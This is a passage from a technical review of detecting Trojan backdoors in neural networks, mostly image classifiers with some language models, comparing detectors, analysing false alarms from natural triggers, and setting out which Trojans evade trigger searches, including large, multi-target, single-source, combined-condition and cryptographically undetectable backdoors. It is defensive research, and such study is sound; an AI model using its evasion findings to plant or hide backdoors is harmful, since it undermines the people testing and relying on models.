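B3D did about as well without the weights as Neural Cleanse and TABOR did with them, partly because the tests were easy. The patches covered less than 1% of the image, and when such a small change sends nearly every image to one class, even a rough gradient is enough to find it. On traffic signs every detector scored 100%, so a better search could not have scored higher.

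The detectors also all looked for a small patch and then for a class whose mask was unusually small, so they tended to fail on the same models. In the ImageNet test, one of the three trigger patterns caused most of the misses. Neural Cleanse missed five of the 50 models with that pattern, TABOR and B3D missed seven each, and B3D-SS missed eight. None of the four missed more than two of the other 100 Trojaned models. Better gradients do not help much when the recovered mask is too large for the outlier test to detect.

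B3D made up for some of its disadvantage by searching for solid masks. On CIFAR-10, this helped it to flag only two of the 50 clean models, while Neural Cleanse flagged eight. In one clean model, Neural Cleanse found a faint mask for class 1 that covered a large area but had a total size of only 20.5. The median for all classes was 35.6, so it flagged the class. B3D's mask for the same class was closer to the median, at 31.6 against 42.2, and B3D passed the model. This advantage is unrelated to access, since a tester with the weights could search for solid masks too.

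Choosing the right thing to search for can matter more than having access to the weights. BAIT searches for a language model's harmful output instead of the trigger, and it needs no gradients. Reese and colleagues report that in tests by BAIT's designers, it had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that searched for a trigger and an output together. BAIT also came first in TrojAI's language-model round with a perfect score. It did less well in later tests by other researchers, which suggests that its advantage depends on the models tested.

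Dong and colleagues let B3D run until it converged, so their comparison measures its accuracy with unlimited queries. A tester limited to 100,000 queries would run out after 31 steps on the first class.

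## When does a clean model look like a Trojaned one?

A longer search is more likely to find a planted trigger, but also more likely to find a sticker that works on a clean model. False alarms have three main causes: some clean models have triggers that nobody planted, the outlier test can flag ordinary differences between classes as a Trojan, and some networks are easy to fool in general.

### Triggers nobody planted

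DeBackdoor's false alarms on handwritten digits came from patches large enough to turn one digit into another. A 10 × 10 patch covers about 13% of a 28 × 28 image, and if it changes a 3 into an 8, classifying the image as an 8 is correct.

Popovic and colleagues found that the patches recovered from clean models clustered in the centre of the image, where the digit is. On Trojaned models, DeBackdoor identified the right target class 94.4% of the time, and every wrong answer was the digit 8. A natural trigger can therefore lead a tester to the wrong target class even when they have correctly flagged the model.

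Searches on clean models also tended to end at particular classes in other datasets, such as class 75 of CIFAR-100 and class 11 of the traffic signs. The AUROC on these datasets was still 1.0, compared with 0.9 on digits, so those classes were easier to reach than other classes but not as easy as a planted target.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is the main study of natural triggers. It covers 56 models that people download: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyse computer programs. It reports at least one natural trigger in every model, and 315 in total. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign 93.82% of 50,000 test images to a single class. The planted trigger shown for comparison covers 4.6%. In a classifier of film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes"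 changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

The total of 315 depends on what counts as a trigger. Tao and colleagues require that a trigger not change a person's answer, but they approximate this by accepting any change no larger than a planted trigger of the same type. This rule includes "composite" triggers, which replace half of the picture with half of another. The table gives success rates for 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks, using the best of five or six target classes for each network.

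| Type of natural trigger | Average success rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Half of another image | 99.95% | 99.9–100% |
| Patch | 88.3% | 75.9–95.5% |
| Blended pattern | 86.4% | 61.3–99.9% |
| Photo filter | 68.0% | 29.5–94.4% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 31.5% | 18.9–46.4% |

Three of the 20 networks had a patch that worked on more than 95% of images, the threshold at which DeBackdoor flags a model. No warp reached 50%. A working warp is therefore better evidence of tampering than a working patch, at least on these photographs.

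Tao and colleagues trace natural triggers mainly to the training data. They made triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks, then tried them on networks of other designs trained on the same images. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, probably because the networks had all learned the same superficial features.

### Mistakes or real weaknesses?

A natural trigger is a false alarm for a tester checking whether someone tampered with the model, but a real finding for one checking whether the model is safe to use. Tao and colleagues consider natural triggers as dangerous as planted ones, because an attacker can put either kind on a road sign as a sticker. An attacker needs no access to the model's training to use a natural trigger, and may be able to design the sticker using a public model trained on the same data.

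Natural triggers can also be harder to screen out. STRIP, the input detector that looks for suspiciously stable answers, missed fewer than 20% of inputs with natural patches on only three of 20 ImageNet classifiers. But an attacker who relies on a natural trigger can't choose a harmless-looking sticker, such as a yellow note.

Reese and colleagues, the TrojAI evaluators, found that natural triggers were weaker than planted ones. They used gradients to design patches for clean and Trojaned traffic-sign models, then excluded any patch that had reproduced a planted trigger. No remaining patch the size of a planted trigger worked on more than 80% of images, while the planted triggers almost always worked on 100%. They concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted the programme's scores.

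That conclusion is less certain for clean models that cause false alarms, because the experiment used a round with hardly any of them. Only one of its 108 clean models was misjudged by at least half of the teams, compared with 36 of 252 in the worst round. The round's models had also been trained to resist adversarial examples, which may have made natural triggers harder to find than in the ordinary models that Tao and colleagues downloaded.

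In the round that supplied the models for the sweep of coloured squares, at least half of the teams misjudged 11 of 144 clean models. Most of Zhang and colleagues' errors on 288 models were false alarms, about half from the polygon stage and half from the filter stage. They report that these clean models and Trojaned ones gave "almost identical responses", and suspect that some are "fake" clean models with natural Trojans. They had not found a way to tell these clean models from Trojaned ones.

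The sweep counts a confident change to *any* wrong class, so some of those alarms may come from clean models that misclassify filtered signs in many different ways. A tester could check whether the wrong answers are mostly the same. If a filter turns most signs into "Stop", the model has a trigger, natural or planted. If the answers are scattered over ten classes, the filter has probably just made the signs hard to read.

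Reese and colleagues also looked for what the misjudged clean models had in common. In one round of image classifiers, the misjudged models tended to have had the strongest adversarial training. In a round of review classifiers, half were trained on the same collection of reviews, out of 11 collections. But neither pattern held in every round, and detectors correctly passed many clean models with the same settings, so the cause is still unclear.

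A planted trigger can also have a legitimate purpose. Some owners train a secret trigger into a model as a watermark, so they can later prove the model is theirs. Popovic and colleagues note that DeBackdoor may flag this watermark because it works like a Trojan. The tester then has to ask the vendor what the trigger is for.

### The outlier test on a clean model

The outlier test can raise an alarm even when no small sticker works. Dong and colleagues give the mask sizes that three detectors found for a single clean CIFAR-10 model:

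| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 37.78 | 20.48 | 30.10 | 36.31 | 34.90 | 34.67 | 37.78 | 44.82 | 38.19 | 31.11 |
| B3D | 43.08 | 31.59 | 40.94 | 40.71 | 47.13 | 41.31 | 43.91 | 56.29 | 51.42 | 35.01 |
| B3D-SS | 53.83 | 27.77 | 25.57 | 34.40 | 55.91 | 42.79 | 31.33 | 61.66 | 39.86 | 38.13 |

For Neural Cleanse, the median is 35.6 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 2.38. Class 1 therefore has an anomaly index of

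(35.6 − 20.48) / (1.4826 × 2.38) = 4.3

which is well above the usual cut-off of 2, so Neural Cleanse flags the clean model. For B3D, the median is 42.2 and the MAD is 3.33, which gives

(42.2 − 31.59) / (1.4826 × 3.33) = 2.15

By the same cut-off, B3D should flag the model too, but Dong and colleagues attribute the false alarm to Neural Cleanse alone. They do not state their cut-off, though any value between 2.2 and 4.2 would produce these verdicts. A tester who reimplemented B3D with the standard cut-off would therefore get a false alarm from it as well.

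The index also depends heavily on the masks for the classes not under suspicion. B3D-SS's smallest mask is 34% below its median, compared with 25% for B3D, but B3D-SS's index is only 0.96 because its other masks vary more. With ten classes, the MAD is the average of the fifth and sixth smallest deviations, which for B3D are 1.7 and 4.9. Using only the smaller deviation would raise B3D's index from 2.15 to 4.2, and using only the larger would lower it to 1.4.

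Even without such instability, testing many classes raises the chance of a false alarm. If mask sizes were normally distributed with a known spread, a clean model with ten classes would have a 21% chance of at least one mask more than two standard deviations below the mean, and a clean model with 43 classes would have a 63% chance. But none of the four detectors that Dong and colleagues compared flagged any of their 43 clean traffic-sign models. Either their cut-off was higher than 2 or unusually small masks are rarer than a normal distribution predicts.

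Their extra rule did not cause this false alarm, because it flags only masks smaller than a quarter of the median, which here means below 8.9 for Neural Cleanse or 10.5 for B3D. The rule can only add alarms, since the MAD test can still flag a class that passes it. A tester could instead flag a class only if it fails both tests, which would clear this model. The planted triggers on CIFAR-10 would probably still be flagged, because their recovered masks had average sizes below 4. This stricter rule would be more likely to miss Trojans that need larger masks.

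### Faint masks

Dong and colleagues attribute Neural Cleanse's extra false alarms to faint masks like the one for class 1. At the extreme, a mask of size 20.5 could cover all 1,024 pixels at 2% strength, changing each colour by at most five of its 255 levels. That change would be more like a universal perturbation than a sticker.

The table gives the number of clean models that each detector flagged:

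| Clean models | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | B3D | B3D-SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (50 models) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 (50 models) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Traffic signs (43 models) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet subset (50 models) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first row supports this explanation. TABOR also allows faint masks but penalises scattered ones, and it falls between Neural Cleanse and B3D in false alarms. In the second row, however, Neural Cleanse and B3D tie, so faint masks do not cause extra false alarms in every network.

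A tester can check for a faint mask by rounding every entry to 0 or 1 and trying the sticker again. A solid sticker will barely change, while a mask with no entry above one half will disappear.

### When the whole network is fragile

Most detectors try to avoid mistaking general fragility for a Trojan. Fares and Nandakumar, in *Attack To Defend*, a paper from the 2024 CVPR conference, instead treat fragility as the evidence. Their detector, A2D, doesn't reconstruct a trigger. It relies on the idea that adversarial examples fool Trojaned networks more easily than clean ones, and needs only labels from the suspect:

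1. Train a reference network on a small set of clean images. In the experiments, this set was 2% of the original training data.
2. Use the reference network's gradients to make adversarial examples, with the smallest disturbance that fools it on nearly every image.
3. Show the suspect model the clean images and their adversarial versions, and measure its accuracy on both.
4. Flag the model if its sensitivity exceeds a threshold.

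The sensitivity is the share of the model's accuracy that the disturbance removes:

sensitivity = (clean accuracy − adversarial accuracy) / clean accuracy

A model scores 0.5 if its accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, and 0.7 if it falls to 27%. The threshold was typically between 0.6 and 0.7. About 100 images are enough, so a test takes around 200 queries, whereas searches for a trigger can take millions.

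To see why the method works, Fares and Nandakumar identified the 10,000 neurons whose activations changed most when they added the trigger to an image, then did the same for an adversarial example made from that image. The two sets overlapped more in Trojaned models than in clean ones, though the size of the difference varied with the network and the attack. This suggests that adversarial examples exploit the shortcut that training created for the trigger.

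A2D detected 92.8% of CIFAR-10 models with patch Trojans, with false alarms on 6.8% of clean ones. On traffic signs, the figures were 98.8% and 5.2%. With warps and several other triggers, there were no false alarms on either dataset. The false-alarm rate depends only on the clean models and the threshold, so one of these must have differed between the experiments. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the fewest false alarms, which a buyer with one model cannot do. For warps on CIFAR-10, they also report perfect detection without false alarms but an AUROC of 0.969, which is inconsistent because separating all the models with a single threshold would require an AUROC of 1.

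A clean model would get a Trojan-like score if adversarial examples fooled it for a reason other than a Trojan. This could happen if it was trained on too few images or picked up the same superficial features as the reference network. The experiments provide little evidence about such models, because the 50 clean models for each dataset were all trained on the full training set. Changing the network designs made little difference, with A2D correct about 93% to 100% of the time in every combination. Fares and Nandakumar conclude that sensitivity depends mainly on the data, so clean models trained on unusual data most need testing.

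Adversarial training should lower a clean model's A2D score, because it is meant to make the model harder to fool. In some TrojAI rounds, adversarial training was more common among the clean models that detectors misjudged. A2D and a search for triggers may therefore raise false alarms on different models. Requiring both to flag a model could remove some false alarms, but would also miss any Trojan that either method misses.

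### Why more searching raises more false alarms

Every additional sticker is another chance for a clean model to fail the test, which is why Zhang and colleagues stopped their sweep at four colours. A simple calculation reproduces this limit. Suppose that each new colour is an independent attempt that exposes 54.14% of Trojaned models, the rate they measured for one colour, and flags 3% of clean ones, a figure chosen for illustration:

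| Colours tried | Trojaned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Accuracy with equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1% | 3.0% | 75.6% |
| 2 | 79.0% | 5.9% | 86.5% |
| 4 | 95.6% | 11.5% | 92.1% |
| 6 | 99.1% | 16.7% | 91.2% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 21.6% | 89.1% |

After four colours, few Trojaned models are left to find, but most clean models can still fail.

Searching more classes, templates or pairs of classes also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each search of a clean model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, 43 independent searches, one for each class, would flag 4% of clean traffic-sign models. Searching all 1,806 pairs of source and target classes would flag 84%. Real searches of one model are not independent, so the true increase would probably be smaller, but a threshold that suits 43 searches may be too low for 1,806.

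### How many alarms are correct?

The experiments usually test about as many Trojaned models as clean ones, or more. In practice, Trojans are probably much rarer. If a share π of models have a Trojan, and a detector flags a share d of Trojaned models and f of clean ones, the share of alarms that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

On CIFAR-10, B3D flags 98% of Trojaned models and 4% of clean ones. At those rates, 96% of alarms would be correct if half of all models had Trojans, about 20% if 1% did, and only 2% if 0.1% did.

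The one-in-five figure is uncertain because the 4% false-alarm rate comes from only 50 clean models. The long-run rate could be anywhere from 0.5%, which would make about two thirds of the alarms correct, to 14%, which would make only 7% correct. Neural Cleanse raised eight false alarms in 50, so only about one in 17 of its alarms would be correct. We would therefore learn more about a detector's practical value by testing more clean models than by testing more Trojaned ones.

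### Checks that help

A tester can follow up an alarm by trying the recovered sticker on fresh images, because the search picks the best of thousands of stickers and some will have scored well by luck. A sticker that works on 85% of images has about a 4% chance of succeeding on at least 31 of any 32, so a search that tries many such stickers on the same batch will probably find one that does. Such a sticker has only about a 0.2% chance of succeeding on at least 95 of 100 fresh images. But success on fresh images doesn't rule out a natural trigger. Tao and colleagues constructed their ImageNet triggers with 300 images, and the 0.9% patch still worked on most of the 50,000 test images.

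Limiting the size of the trigger prevents false alarms from patches that turn the object into a different one. The limit has to suit the images, because a patch that can turn a 3 into an 8 may leave the object in a photograph recognizable. People can help set the limit by naming what they see in images with the largest allowed patch. If they also see a patched 3 as an 8, the patch is too large. A size limit cannot exclude every natural trigger, though, since some are smaller than planted ones.

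The most useful comparison is with models known to be clean. A natural trigger comes from the training data, so it should often work on other networks trained on the same data, while an attacker's arbitrary trigger should not. The tester can download a few clean networks trained on that data, paste the reconstructed trigger onto the same images and count how often each network gives the target answer. Suppose this check cleared nine out of ten false alarms and no real Trojans. In a batch of 1,000 models with ten Trojans, B3D's roughly 40 false alarms would fall to four, and about 70% of the remaining alarms would be correct. The check is not conclusive, because some natural triggers work on only about half of the images on another network.

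A tester who has the weights can also use the neuron comparison introduced in *EX-RAY* (2021). *EX-RAY* reports that this check removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms raised by the white-box detector ABS, but increased missed Trojans by up to 30%.

Clean models can also help set the threshold, but only if their training resembles the suspect's. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a language model's weights. The detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After every model's weight changes were rescaled to the typical size in clean models, the detector no longer flagged those two and still caught all 50 Trojaned models.

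## Which Trojans does the search miss?

Most trigger searches assume that the trigger is small, leads to one target class, works on images of every class, and makes a kind of change the tester can describe. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the search can miss the Trojan no matter how long it runs.

### Large triggers

AEVA, the label-only detector, looks for a sharp peak in the change that moves an image into the target class. A larger trigger spreads that change over more pixels, which lowers the peak. If the change were spread evenly, each pixel would account for 6.3% of it in a 4 × 4 trigger but only 0.5% in a 14 × 14 trigger.

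Guo and colleagues tested how trigger size affects AEVA on TinyImageNet, using 60 Trojaned models for each size and each of two attacks. AEVA classified at least 71.7% of them correctly when the square trigger was smaller than 14 × 14 pixels, but could not identify the target class with larger ones. Trigger shape mattered much less. AEVA detected all ten CIFAR-10 models whose triggers did not form a compact patch, and at least 90% of the TinyImageNet models with each of three other shapes.

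Neural Cleanse reached its limit on traffic signs at the same number of pixels, but a square of that size covers 19% of a traffic-sign image and only 4.8% of a TinyImageNet image. AEVA therefore seems to fail when the square is much smaller relative to the image.

Guo and colleagues reply that large triggers are impractical because people can see them, and that large but faint ones make the model oversensitive to noise. The first point matters only if someone looks at the inputs, and nobody checks each picture that a car's camera takes. A visible object also need not look suspicious. The attack by Gu and colleagues worked with a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign.

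The second argument is stronger but covers fewer triggers. The noise test clearly exposes a faint pattern that covers the whole picture. With a faint 16 × 16 pattern, a quarter of a CIFAR-10 picture, slight noise changed the labels of only 6.42% of clean images, compared with 0.2% in clean models. A tester could notice that difference only by knowing how clean models react. The argument doesn't apply to a large solid patch, because slight noise does not resemble one.

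### Several target classes

The outlier test is designed to detect one class that differs from the rest, so it gets weaker as the attacker adds target classes. Suppose the ten classes of a clean model need masks of size 76, 80, 84, 88, 90, 92, 96, 100, 104 and 110, and a Trojan cuts the mask to 10 for each target class, starting with the class that has the smallest mask.

| Target classes | Median size | Median absolute deviation | Anomaly index of a target |
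|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 91 | 11 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 91 | 16 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 51 | 41 | 0.67 |

Neural Cleanse, with its cut-off of 2, would detect a Trojan with four targets but not one with five. AEVA applies the same arithmetic to peaks instead of masks, and its cut-off of 4 would miss the Trojan with four targets. In practice, AEVA failed slightly earlier. When Guo and colleagues tested it on 60 CIFAR-10 models with a separate 2 × 2 trigger for each target, it remained effective, with at least 78.3% accuracy, only with fewer than three targets.

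They argue that adding targets lowers the model's accuracy. On the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, planting triggers for more than 14 classes lowered it by about three percentage points. Fourteen is only 7% of the classes, so when a model has many classes, its accuracy may drop well before the outlier test fails. But a buyer without a clean copy would probably not notice a three-point drop. And when there are only ten classes, an attacker can target all of them with little loss of accuracy, as Gu and colleagues showed with their All2All digit classifier.

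More target classes can even help the tester. Popovic and colleagues tested an attack that generates many triggers for different target classes, and the older detectors tended to do better as the number of triggers grew. They explain that such an attack leaves a large footprint and that a detector has to find only one of the triggers. Their own detector, DeBackdoor, has no outlier test, so it avoids the problem that multiple targets can cause for such tests.

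### Triggers for one source class

Guo and colleagues note in their overview of attacks and defences that trigger reconstruction assumes a trigger that works on inputs from any class. This assumption does not hold for a One2One Trojan.

Suppose a sign classifier has ten classes and a Trojan sticker that turns only "Speed limit (50)" into "Stop". If a tester pastes the exact planted sticker on 100 signs, ten of each class, it changes the label of only ten. Suppose also that, without the sticker, the cross-entropy loss for the label "Stop" is 4.6 on each of the 90 signs that aren't stop signs. The sticker lowers the average loss on those 90 signs to about 4.1, although on the "Speed limit (50)" signs alone the loss would fall almost to zero.

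The planted sticker therefore has little advantage in the search. Neural Cleanse also aims for a success rate of 99%, so it has to enlarge the sticker until the model classifies images from the other eight classes as "Stop" too. The Trojan doesn't make those images any easier to misclassify, so the final mask is likely to be about as large as the mask for a class that no Trojan targets.

The tester can restore the signal by running DeBackdoor's search on each pair of source and target classes. This takes 10 × 9 = 90 searches instead of 10, which raises the total from 3.2 million queries to 28.8 million at DeBackdoor's 320,000 queries per search. Searching by pair also covers Trojans with several source classes, because a sticker that works on three classes works on each of them alone.

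Popovic and colleagues report these detection rates for patch triggers:

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse, All2One | Neural Cleanse, One2One | DeBackdoor, One2One |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 7% | 88% |
| 20 classes from ImageNet | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 83% | 23% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse flagged 5% of the clean models, so its 7% on One2One Trojans is hardly better than chance.

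Pairwise searches add a difficulty because some pairs of classes are naturally close. In a clean model, a small patch that turns a 3 into an 8 is easier to find than one that turns every digit into an 8. The tester also needs enough clean images of every class to fill a batch from that class alone.

### More than one trigger

Dong and colleagues planted two triggers for the same target class, class 0, in one model, and B3D recovered only one of them, probably because that one was easier to find. When they planted two triggers with different target classes in another model, B3D found both, since it searches each class separately. Each result comes from a single model, so they don't show how often either outcome occurs.

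Finding one working trigger is enough to detect a Trojan, but an owner who retrains the model to ignore only that trigger may leave another working. Qiao and colleagues had this problem even with a single planted trigger.

The missed trigger should matter less for Dong and colleagues' input screen, which rejects an image if adding the recovered trigger hardly changes the model's probabilities. The model already assigns an image with the missed trigger to class 0 and will probably still do so with the recovered trigger added, so the screen should reject the image. A missed trigger for another class is more dangerous, because adding the recovered trigger would probably change the output and make the image look clean. Dong and colleagues did not test either case.

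### Triggers that are hard to describe

A template covers only the changes the tester thought of. Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software because it scans for broad families of attack and may miss a new one until someone adds a template. The AEVA paper similarly excludes attacks that change the whole style of a picture from the problem it addresses.

A trigger can also be a meaningful object or scene. In one experiment, models misclassified a ram only when it stood in a green meadow. It's hard to write a template for "meadow", and the trigger affects only one source class. Neural Cleanse detected none of these models and FreeEagle detected 62%, but DeBackdoor detected all of them without a false alarm. Popovic and colleagues don't explain what DeBackdoor found. The models may have learned to respond to the meadow's colour or texture, which a patch or a blended pattern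 can imitate. This was one attack on one dataset, but it shows that a search can detect a trigger that its templates don't describe.

Triggers that change each image differently are less of a problem when one set of parameters generates all the changes, as in a WaNet warp, because the search can then use a template to look for those parameters.

Triggers that combine several conditions are harder, even if the template contains them. Suppose the Trojan needs two stickers at once, and that one random sticker in 1,000 would serve as the first and one in 1,000 as the second. If either sticker alone raises the probability of "Stop" slightly, the search can find one, keep it and look for the other, which takes about 2,000 tries on average. If neither has any effect alone, the search has to draw both together by luck:

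1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one in a million

Every incomplete trigger then has the same loss, so the search has no slope to follow. B3D's estimated gradient is only noise, and simulated annealing wanders at random. Having the weights doesn't help such a search much, because the true gradient is also zero.

Trained networks are rarely this flat, and partial triggers often have some effect in language models. But *DF-LoGiT* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in an image classifier whose Trojan needed a combination of conditions. Neural Cleanse flagged the wrong class, "pencil sharpener", and the trigger it recovered for the true target worked on 0.00% of images.

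Some Trojans are designed to resist trigger inversion, including ones that an attacker builds into the network's structure, as Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) describe in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*.

A search can also fail when the trigger is an ordinary small patch. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that Neural Cleanse can get stuck in a local optimum and miss the simple Trojans it was designed to find. Repeating the search from several random starting points reduces this risk but multiplies the computation required.

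### Trojaned models with adversarial training

Most detectors were developed on normally trained models, but an attacker can combine the Trojan with adversarial training. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects detection in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*. For each of five datasets, they used 160 clean models and 160 Trojaned ones, with eight kinds of attack. The table gives average accuracy for All2One Trojans. MM-BD is meant to detect many types of trigger, and TRODO is the researchers' own detector.

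| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 55.0% | 47.4% |
| TABOR | 60.2% | 46.6% |
| K-Arm | 65.0% | 54.2% |
| ABS | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| MM-BD | 79.3% | 62.1% |
| TRODO, no clean images | 79.4% | 77.0% |
| TRODO | 90.7% | 87.3% |

(The paper prints 49.4% for Neural Cleanse with adversarial training, but its results for the five datasets average 47.4%.)

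Half of the models were clean, so a detector that called every model clean would score 50%. Neural Cleanse scored close to that even on models trained in the ordinary way, because many of the eight attacks did not use a small patch. Adversarial training lowered the scores of most detectors, though the score of ABS hardly changed.

The results for All2All Trojans are harder to interpret. Neural Cleanse averaged 23.1% with ordinary training, far below what it would get by labeling every model clean. Either it flagged a large share of the clean models, or the researchers used a stricter rule for counting a detection as correct.

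TRODO doesn't reconstruct a trigger. It works as follows:

1. Take images that belong to none of the model's classes, for example by distorting clean images until they no longer show a recognisable object.
2. Record the highest class probability that the model gives each image.
3. Use the model's gradients to alter each image slightly so that this probability rises.
4. Flag the model if the average rise is unusually large compared with a clean reference model.

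TRODO relies on "blind spots" that training leaves in a Trojaned model, where the model confidently assigns a class to an image that belongs to none. Adversarial training stabilises a model on images like those in its training set, but much less on images unlike them. The blind spots remain, so TRODO loses only about three percentage points on adversarially trained models.

TRODO needs the model's weights. A tester with score access could try to use queries to estimate the gradients TRODO needs, but Mirzaei and colleagues did not test this. In five early TrojAI rounds, where some triggers work only under certain conditions, K-Arm was more accurate than TRODO in three, although TRODO was faster in all five. In a later round, TRODO classified only 61.3% of models correctly.

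### What cryptography rules out

Better searches can fix some of these failures, but no efficient search that uses only queries can fix them all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for any training procedure, an attacker can plant a Trojan that no efficient tester can detect from queries. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Except with negligible probability, such a tester cannot find even one input on which the Trojaned model and the original differ.

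The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but modern encryption and digital signatures depend on them, so few researchers doubt it.

The same paper also has a result for testers who can see the weights. This result needs the stronger assumption that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and it covers fewer models, only networks with a single hidden layer trained with a particular method. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends undetectability to deep networks whose weights the tester can see.

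The theorem guarantees that some Trojans escape every efficient query-only detector, so no such detector can be universal. Existing detectors can still find Trojans triggered by stickers, filters or warps, and many attackers may use nothing more sophisticated. The theorem also assumes that the attacker has full control over the finished model. Someone who can only add poisoned images to a public dataset has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect data poisoning to leave traces that a tester with the weights could find.

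The result limits what a benchmark can show. A 98% detection rate means that the detector caught 98% of the Trojans researchers chose to plant, but an attacker who knows which detector the buyer uses can plant a different kind.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also consider defences that don't require detecting the Trojan. One adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers, which takes only a fixed number of queries. Small changes to the input then have little effect on the result, whether or not the model has a Trojan. The noise has to be larger than the change the trigger makes, but more noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can also design a trigger that exceeds it.

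### What a negative scan establishes

A negative scan lowers the probability that a model has a Trojan, but how much depends on which Trojans the search can find. Suppose that 1% of models have a Trojan, and that a detector flags 98% of models whose Trojans use small patches and 4% of clean models. If every Trojan uses a small patch, a model that passes has about a 0.02% chance of being Trojaned. If half of the Trojans are of kinds that the detector flags no more often than clean models, the chance is about 0.5%, which is half the original risk, and even a perfect search for patches would hardly lower it further. The tester can't calculate the true figure because nobody knows the real mix of Trojans.

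Within a template, a negative result from random sampling has a definite meaning. If 3,000 stickers drawn at random from the template all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 stickers in it work, because

(1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 0.05

This rules out a Trojan that responds to many stickers, as the TrojAI models did to solid squares, but not one that responds to a single precise pattern. An adaptive search such as DeBackdoor's is more likely to find that pattern, but a failed search gives no such bound because its candidates are not independent random draws.

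A tester who can train even one similar model can check the search by planting a known trigger in that model and seeing whether the search finds it. If it doesn't, a negative result on the suspect model is only weak evidence that the model has no Trojan.

The tester should report a negative result together with the limits of the search, because "no Trojan found" alone claims too much. For example, the tester could write that "in 90 searches of 10,000 steps, one for each pair of classes, no patch of up to 6 × 6 pixels changed more than 95% of the images from one class into another". A buyer would then know that the search did not cover larger patches, filters or warps.
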